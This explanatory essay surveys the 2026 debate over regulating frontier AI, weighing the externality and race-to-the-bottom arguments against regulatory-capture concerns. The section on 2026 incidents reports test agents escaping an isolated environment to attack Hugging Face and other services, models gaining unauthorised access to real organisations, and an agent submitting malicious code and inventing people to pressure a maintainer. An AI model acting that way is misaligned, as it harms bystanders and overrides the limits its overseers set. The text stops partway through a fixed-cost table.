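# Regulating AI Development: The Public-Good Case and the Concern That Rules Entrench Large Firms

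## What the dispute is about

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked for more oversight of their own work. On the 12th Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the rate at which AI models improve, partly with government help. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed it within nine hours. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down at any time, and that if they didn't, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

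Many researchers and officials, and some AI companies, hold that advanced AI can harm people who have no say in how companies build it, so the public needs some control over its development. Opponents answer that such control tends to protect firms that are already large, at the expense of startups and people who publish AI models for anyone to use. Both sides say they want to keep AI out of the hands of a few, which makes the dispute confusing to newcomers.

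### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so they set a threshold of training computation, revenue or spending above which a rule applies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

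An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, which is a problem for any rule that assumes a company keeps control of its product.

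An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the people making the transaction ignore it. AI produced a fairly literal example in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and Hugging Face was a bystander. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, nearly all of it to third parties.

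A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. Safety work seems to be at least partly a public good. A company that delays a product to check it bears all the lost sales, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. The size of the shortfall is open to argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that competition supplies more safety than one might expect. He says recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies become more interested in the practice. He also concedes that commercial pressure works against safety.

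The opposing side's central term is regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. The Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the standard example, the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Board once decided which airlines could fly which US routes, and it did not approve a single new trunk (long-distance) carrier in 40 years. This benefited the incumbents, the airlines already established at the top of the market.

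Regulatory capture is a claim about how a rule was made or who administers it. A rule can also entrench incumbents without anyone intending it, through fixed compliance costs, which are about the same whatever the firm's size. If an audit costs $2 million, that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 20 percent for one with $10 million. People in this debate often confuse the two claims, which need different evidence. Showing that Anthropic's motives are pure, for example, would not show whether the audit puts startups at a disadvantage.

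Concentration of access means that only a few firms or governments can build, obtain, use or oversee the strongest AI. Each side accuses the other of causing it.

### What "regulation" can mean

"Regulating AI" covers measures that would affect a small company very differently. When Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, he discussed testing and disclosure requirements, access for independent researchers, limits on use, outright bans, liability for harm and voluntary action by industry (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

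Voluntary commitments are the least strict form of regulation. The main current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because Trump had ordered the government to use that term in place of "AI". The accord is one page long and provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". The entrenchment concern is weakest here because a promise that no court enforces places no burden on startups, but somebody still decides which companies take part in the discussions. When the White House met the big developers in August about how to handle frontier models, smaller labs were unhappy that the government was keeping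 its rulebook private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

Transparency rules are one step stricter. They require a company to publish its safety plans or report incidents but leave it free to build and release what it likes. Compliance mostly takes staff time, and a threshold can exempt small firms entirely. At this level, companies complain about the number of separate laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A firm with a large legal department can comply with 131 laws more easily than a firm with none, though most of those laws presumably don't concern training frontier models.

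The next step is mandatory audits, in which an outsider checks whether the company does what its safety plan promises. The most intrusive form, which Anthropic has accepted voluntarily, uses embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside the company. At this stage the fixed-cost argument starts to matter, and so does the question of who does the checking. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press for *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that AI has no universal testing standards like those for aviation or restaurants. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, said in the same article that the companies were choosing their own evaluators and drawing up the audit terms. An audit law that left this unchanged would be open to capture even if the audits were cheap.

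Under an approval regime, such as licensing, a regulator can block the training, use or release of a model. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compared the idea to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a licence from a commission. Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence too. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. IBM is much older and larger than OpenAI, so its reluctance doesn't fit the simple story that big companies want licences. Still, the worry about entrenchment is strongest for approval regimes, because a licensing agency can refuse entry, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did, whereas a transparency rule makes entry more expensive.

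Speed limits cap how fast developers may advance. Amodei's November essay includes one aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI with little human involvement. The effect on competition depends on which firms the limit binds. If it holds back only the leaders, the firms behind them catch up, which reduces entrenchment. If it holds back everyone, firms keep their current ranking. Speed limits also raise an antitrust problem, since rivals who agree on how fast to improve their products look a lot like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, and Sacks sees this as grounds for suspicion.

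The strictest proposals are bans. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed permanently outlawing superintelligence, AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, and a campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A ban would hit the largest developers hardest because they are closest to what it forbids, so it would be odd to suspect them of wanting one. However, they would keep the products they already sell, and the governments enforcing the ban would gain considerable power over everyone else.

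Liability applies after harm has happened and doesn't require companies to get permission beforehand. Sacks prefers it to an approval regime. The European Union is about to adopt a strict version, under which producers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. The rules start on 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability appeals to people worried about entrenchment because it grows with the harm a product does, whereas an audit costs roughly the same for every company. It works less well for extreme harms. A company with $10 million cannot pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it far less than it deters a giant, and no payment can undo the worst outcomes.

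All of these are rules on developing or supplying models. In 2023, IBM argued that governments should regulate particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections, and not the underlying technology. That is a separate argument, discussed below only where it bears on development.

### How it got here

- May 2023: Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).
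- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models.
- July 2025: the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers and the first state law of its kind, and New York followed with its own in December.
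- December 2025: Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department effort to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei published his essay, rival chief executives endorsed it, and Sacks replied.
- 23 September 2026: Amodei and Altman asked the United Nations for regulation, a scene the Associated Press described in *Tech Leaders to UN* (2026).
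- 29 September 2026: six companies signed the White House accord.
- January 2027: Democrats take control of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Much of the middle of that list concerns disputes over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Federal rules can be a "floor," which lets states be stricter, or a "ceiling," which does not. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding certain new obligations, but one of its two sponsors is now rewriting it as a floor. Congress has not settled the question.

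Views on AI regulation only partly follow party lines. Trump leads the opposition to new rules and most Democrats want them, yet the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon were both due to speak at the same AI conference in September, according to ABC News's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Some of the harshest critics of the companies want much more regulation. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said Congress should act but "shouldn't just do whatever the AI bros tell them to", according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'*.

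### Where the sides part

Who bears the compliance costs can partly be calculated. The argument that a rule entrenches large firms is strong if compliance costs millions whatever the firm's size, but much weaker if compliance costs little or small firms are exempt.

The dispute is partly about which companies AI rules would cover. Supporters say they mean only the handful at the frontier. Sacks suspects that the same evaluators would end up policing competitors far from the frontier. A threshold set in computing operations or dollars may also cover different firms in five years than it does today.

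Open models are harder to regulate, because a developer who gives its weights away may have no revenue from them to pay an auditor and no way to withdraw a release that a regulator objects to. It could therefore be unable to follow a rule that would only be expensive for a closed company.

The dispute is also about the companies' motives. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies were "creating a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long argued for regulation, even when this got it accused of regulatory capture. Motives are hard to observe, and knowing them would settle less of the dispute than either side seems to think, because a company can propose a good rule out of self-interest or sincerely propose one that happens to ruin its competitors.

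The last disagreement is over who would hold power over AI if governments did nothing. Opponents tend to compare regulation with an open market where anyone can compete. But Sacks himself says that Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly at the frontier, and they got there without a licensing agency.

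## The case for public oversight of AI development

Supporters of oversight argue that someone who buys a bad product can complain, sue or shop elsewhere, but many of the harms from AI fall on people who never bought anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives the example of sexual images made without the consent of the person they show. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, and the developer doesn't pay for it, so companies have too little reason to spend money on preventing it.

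### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can spend $100 million on extra safety work that cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. That reduces the expected loss by $1 billion, so society's expected net gain is $900 million.

The company has less to lose, because a disaster can bankrupt it but can't cost it more than it has. If that is $5 billion, one percent of it is $50 million, half of what the safety work costs. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore skip the work, even if nobody there has bad intentions.

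The spending pays for itself only if the company has at least $10 billion to lose. A startup worth $100 million would have to spend all of it to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. The gap between what society gains and what the firm gains is therefore widest for the smallest firms, which is a problem for proposals to exempt startups from the rules. Supporters of exemptions usually reply that startups can't cause $100 billion disasters because they can't afford to train models that capable. That may well be true in a given year, but it is an assumption about technology that somebody has to keep checking.

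By the same calculation, a company that could pay the whole $100 billion, and expected to have to, would spend the $100 million, because doing so would save it an expected $1 billion. It would still spend the money unless it thought its chance of having to pay was below one in ten. On this argument alone, the largest firms need the least supervision, provided that the courts work. Supporters therefore need another argument for regulating frontier developers, and they point to competition.

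### Why one careful company isn't enough

A company's spending on safety also benefits its competitors. If a lab publishes a better way to make models behave, rivals can copy it for free. Delaying a model for safety has a similar effect. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, reported that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and its methods for making models act as intended. If the delay makes the model safer, everybody benefits, but only Anthropic loses six weeks or more, which its rivals can use to gain ground.

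An anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, expected market forces to push firms to release models even when the firms knew internally that serious harm was probable.

Some of the people running AI companies say they would rather go slower. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. It is also roughly why supporters of public oversight want government involved, since a law can bind all the companies at once and a promise binds only the company that makes it.

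A little experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option immediately gave faster progress and higher payoffs, but it built up a risk to the player who chose it, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The opponent's behaviour, the fear of falling behind and the players' own taste for risk drove unsafe choices. Volunteers' choices in a game are weak evidence of how a board of directors would act. Because the risk fell on the player who took it, the experiment tests the effect of competitive pressure but not harm to strangers.

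### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

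Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is 2, an advantage in capability can put a team ahead by up to twice as much as dropping every precaution would.

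Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins one time in n. Now let one team shave a sliver, ε, off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. The sliver also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if that team wins, so the cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

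s = µ / (e × n)

and if µ is at least e × n, every team chooses total safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

The number of teams is in the denominator, so safety falls as more teams compete. An additional team doesn't change the benefit of cutting corners, but it reduces the downside, because each team becomes less likely to be the one whose corner-cutting decides the outcome.

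Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that AI development becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities, a result they call surprising. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is, and it takes only as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to skip its own and overtake it.

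As an exception, extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. The exception offers little reassurance, since at that level of enmity extra teams begin to lower the risk only once it is already down to about 5 percent.

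In this model, a disaster leaves every team with zero, the worst possible outcome, and there are no outsiders to bear any of the harm. The teams skimp on safety anyway, so the race is a separate problem from the externality. A company with everything to lose can still be reckless if it thinks a rival is about to win. The model therefore applies to very large companies, which the invented example did not cover.

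The model is very simple, though, and the paper lists several of its simplifications. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, no team responds as the race goes on, and a single team takes the only prize, whereas real developers sell competing products for years. Nobody can measure µ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages can't be used as forecasts, and only the direction of the effects is useful.

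Some models of AI development suggest that safety and open competition conflict. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. In their model, a regulation that drove small rivals out of the market would count as an improvement. More recent theory points the same way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Anyone who uses these models to justify regulation has to accept that they imply a concentrated industry is safer, or explain why competition is worth the extra risk.

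Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether companies could restrain themselves without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, while safety knowledge improves at its own steady rate. When the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, both firms face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they limit their pace, and in between either outcome is possible. Self-restraint can therefore work, which supports the opponents of regulation.

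However, risk here means risk to the firms' own profits. A disaster that ruined many people outside the firms but left them in business would count as low risk, and they would race despite it. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took any of society's losses into account.

### What outsiders cannot see

Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh find that this secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rivals find out and respond. *Racing to Ruin* shows that when firms are very slow to notice that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Those equilibria disappear when firms can see each other perfectly.

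This result need not contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowledge raised the danger, because the firms learn different things in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues let teams learn how strong everyone is and then make one choice, with no chance to react, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch what their rivals do and respond. A disclosure rule could easily provide both kinds of knowledge, so theory doesn't settle whether more transparency between companies is always good.

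Without complete records of an AI incident, victims struggle to prove a case and customers can't tell a careful company from a careless one. After the Hugging Face attack, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had to ask OpenAI publicly for such records so that independent researchers could find out what had happened, according to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*. Insiders don't see everything either. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it was getting harder to understand why the models do what they do.

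### The incidents of 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were models being tested. OpenAI disclosed in late July that they had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems, and later acknowledged that they had accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during outside evaluations, and Meta acknowledged one of its own. Nobody at these companies meant any harm, unlike criminals who download a model to attack someone.

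The incidents show that failures inside a lab can affect outsiders, but not how bad such failures could get. One possible explanation is simply that people set up the tests badly. Analysts whom Shah cites said that OpenAI had not used a fully isolated environment, and a misconfiguration gave Meta's model internet access. Such mistakes are not an argument against oversight, since catching them is a large part of an inspector's job, but they suggest that ordinary safety rules might have prevented some of the incidents.

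The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident on 28 July. It ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026). Of the 19 actions the institute catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from an OpenAI model. In the worst case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the volunteer in charge to accept it, but a human maintainer refused.

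The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off some safeguards, so this was neither an escape nor a test of the products the public uses. Faulty instructions in some runs also made the task harder, which pushed the agents toward worse behaviour. The institute found no real-world harm. In a later analysis, AISI (2026) treated the episode partly as a failure of alignment, meaning the models did not reliably respect the limits people set for them.

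Supporters cite the test because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. But the tester was a public body, and the people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part in its experiment, just as Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's. Public oversight can therefore create externalities too, though in this case the overseer contained the breach within an hour of discovering it and published a report on the incident.

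Public opinion leans toward supporters of oversight. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, the Associated Press reported. The result shows that many people want something done, but it does not show that they prefer licensing to audits, or favor any other particular rule.

### What supporters propose

In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early blueprint for regulating only the most capable models. It proposed public standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and enforcement, possibly including licences. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which helps explain why people worried so early that such rules would entrench large firms.

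In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains that he did not back binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because he expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take. He thought a law written then would probably have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would let people see the risks as they emerged. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, convinced him that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity.

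His June plan takes the US Federal Aviation Administration as its pattern. Models above a threshold of computation would have to undergo tests by a qualified outsider for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated research that speeds up the other three

Amodei's essay proposes that the government could block a model's release if it found the risk unacceptable. He limits that power to the four risks and asks for safeguards against political favouritism. A public agency could test the models, or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* pointed out when the essay was published that it was bound to provoke accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance.

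By the end of November he was asking for more. The five principles in his second essay on pacing, as Mynavi News sets them out, would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it, and they publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party that the government approves, tests and audits the models. The authorities can stop release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable.
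3. Companies accept embedded evaluators.
4. After a large jump in capability, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given capability must meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities can halt training or deployment if they don't.

The June plan concentrated on release, whereas these principles cover work inside the lab. This follows from the argument about secrecy, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before their release. Regulating work inside the lab also gives the state far more power over a company's daily operations. Anthropic has begun testing its own waiting period, but it lasts 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

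Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and would like stricter rules, welcomes the principles but doubts that they would have much effect. He points out that the big labs already test their models and that a company could game a risk report if it wanted to. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept another for real use. He leaves open who would audit the reports, who would decide whether they were good enough, and how freely embedded evaluators can work.

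The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, goes much further. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency has written its rules. People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, though the DeepMind employee stressed that they did not speak for the company.

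The bill's reach depends heavily on its definitions. Under its summary, a system is superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a system that matches people may arrive much sooner than one that exceeds them. The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors have said that today's models can already do that, so by their own description the bill would outlaw existing models, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues. In November Casar floated a "skinny" bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support.

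### Are the dangers speculative?

Reason objects that the Sanders-Casar bill would punish AI systems for things they could do but have not yet done. People make the same objection to frontier regulation in general. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, the incidents of 2026 did little damage, and the forecasts of much worse come largely from people who build the technology or campaign against it. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly", but that is one person's judgement, and there is no track record to check it against.

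Supporters can reply that waiting for proof has its own risks. In the invented example, the safety work is worth doing if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a person could think catastrophe very unlikely and still favour it. The evidence also differs by danger. Unauthorised attacks on strangers' computers have already happened, while for biological weapons, Amodei himself wrote in June only that the risks "may soon follow".

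The objection is stronger against more burdensome rules. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden and produces evidence of whether the dangers are real. A ban would also forgo whatever AI would have achieved in the meantime. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, says the Sanders-Casar bill would put at risk faster medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families, among other benefits. Those benefits are partly speculative too, but they count against a ban, and the evidence so far supports compulsory testing much better than a permanent ban.

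### Do liability and customers already do the job?

Companies already have reasons to act responsibly. Courts can make them pay for harm, and customers and recruits can go elsewhere. Sacks would rely on liability instead of an approval regime. The invented example suggests that his approach has merit for large companies when courts can trace the harm and put a monetary value on it.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company owns or the victim can't get the evidence. A race weakens it further, because a team that expects to lose everything by coming second has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Customers don't make up for this, since they mostly protect themselves. A bank that buys an AI system cares a lot about whether it leaks the bank's data, and probably less about whether the same developer's test agents bother somebody else. Amodei, who has more faith than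 most in market pressure, still writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and he doesn't want companies to gain immunity merely by following the rules.

Compulsory insurance might fix part of this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends making frontier developers insure against catastrophe, so that insurers, who would have to pay, insist on minimum precautions. This would address the problem that a company can't lose more than it has. But it would again put small firms at a disadvantage, because an insurer covering the $100 billion disaster in the example would have to charge at least $1 billion for each percentage point of risk, which hardly any startup could pay.

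## The case that regulation entrenches large firms

Compulsory insurance would keep most startups from developing frontier AI as a side effect. Opponents of AI regulation think many safety rules would do the same, and some suspect the largest AI companies are counting on it. The theory behind that suspicion is about fifty years old and comes from economists who studied oil refineries, trucking and liquor laws.

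### Where the idea comes from

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler asked why an industry would seek rules from the government instead of money. One of his examples was the quota system that limited oil imports into the United States. The quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well. But every new refinery can claim a share of a cash subsidy, whereas a rule that limits who can do business keeps the benefit among existing firms. He proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He thought that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

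Voters let this happen because stopping it wasn't worth the effort for any one of them. The $5 billion came to about $25 a person at the time, while a large refiner had millions at stake. Stigler thought an informed public would have rejected the quotas in a direct vote. But people can't vote on every rule, so they elect representatives and leave them wide discretion.

People now link Stigler's article with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. The article's weak spot is the phrase "as a rule", which a critic in ProMarket calls an overclaim. Stigler himself mentioned industries that the state plainly hurts, such as heavily taxed whiskey. He also found that the biggest firms do not always win. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent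 of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, holds a milder version that fits AI better. In his view, a safety rule can do good on balance and still burden small firms more than large ones, as he thinks drug approval does (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Someone who accepts this can support a rule and still ask how it affects competition.

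In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how a large firm can profit when its competitors' costs go up. A firm that sells below cost to ruin competitors loses money first, and faster than they do, in the hope of charging more later. Raising their costs can be profitable immediately, even if none of them goes out of business. They noted that a compulsory product standard might shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

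Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price goes up by

increase in the small firms' marginal cost ÷ (1 + D / ((1 − σ) × S))

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. D is the percentage by which customers buy less when the price rises by 1 percent, and S is the percentage by which the small firms supply more. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than the firm's average cost does.

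Suppose, hypothetically, that a rule adds $3 to the small firms' marginal cost and 50 cents to the dominant firm's average cost, and that D and S are both 1. If the dominant firm has half the market, the price rises by $1 and the firm gains 50 cents on every unit. If it has 90 percent, the price rises by only 27 cents, because its remaining rivals are too small to move the price much, and the firm loses 23 cents on every unit. So a firm that already has nearly the whole market has little reason to raise its existing rivals' costs, though it may still want to keep out new ones.

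Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* notes that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on costs that vary with output. An audit doesn't fit that theory, because it costs the same however much a company sells and so doesn't change marginal cost. Fixed costs instead protect a large firm by making some small firms close and keeping others from starting. Anyone who says that audits entrench the AI leaders should therefore be able to describe a company that would have competed with them if audits weren't required.

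Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how such rules win public support. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, he was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. The title refers to two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers liked them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. The two groups don't have to meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to support the laws, and the bootleggers help with money.

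Yandle's 1999 *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* adds that bootleggers care about the details of a rule, since they benefit from a ban on Sunday sales but would be ruined by a ban on Sunday drinking. His warning signs include stricter limits for newcomers than for existing firms, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result. These signs are easier to check than motives because most of them are in the text of the law. He also thought that companies prefer a federal statute to lawsuits, because judges are unpredictable and an industry can't build a cartel around court decisions.

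### The charge against the AI companies

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in startups, says Biden administration officials told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he should not fund AI startups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes his account, which is one man's recollection, partly in paraphrase, and he has money at stake. If it is accurate, the big companies would hardly have needed to capture the government, because officials were already offering them protection. Andreessen's firm, which calls startups "Little Tech", argues that rules designed around the largest companies, often with their help, do the most damage to companies that can't afford compliance staff.

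In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* (2025) reported. He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

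When Trump's AI advisor accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", he was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, but the dispute seems to have been mostly about SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic had supported. Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025). SB 53 would be an odd way to close a market, since it doesn't require anyone to get permission to build or sell anything.

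A rule can help large firms through its costs, the delays it causes, who writes it, or what it lets competitors agree on. Sacks and his allies have alleged all four at various times, but a rule can work in one of these ways without the others.

### Fixed costs

Erick Erickson applied the fixed-cost argument to AI audits in a Townhall column in September 2026. (He added that Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column at his request.)

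Suppose, again with invented figures, that complying with an AI law costs every company $20 million a year regardless of size, and that each kept 10 percent of its revenue as profit before the law took effect.

| Annual revenue | Compliance as share of revenue | Profit before the law | Profit after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.02% | $10 billion | $9.98 billion |
| $500 million | 4% | $50 million | $30 million |
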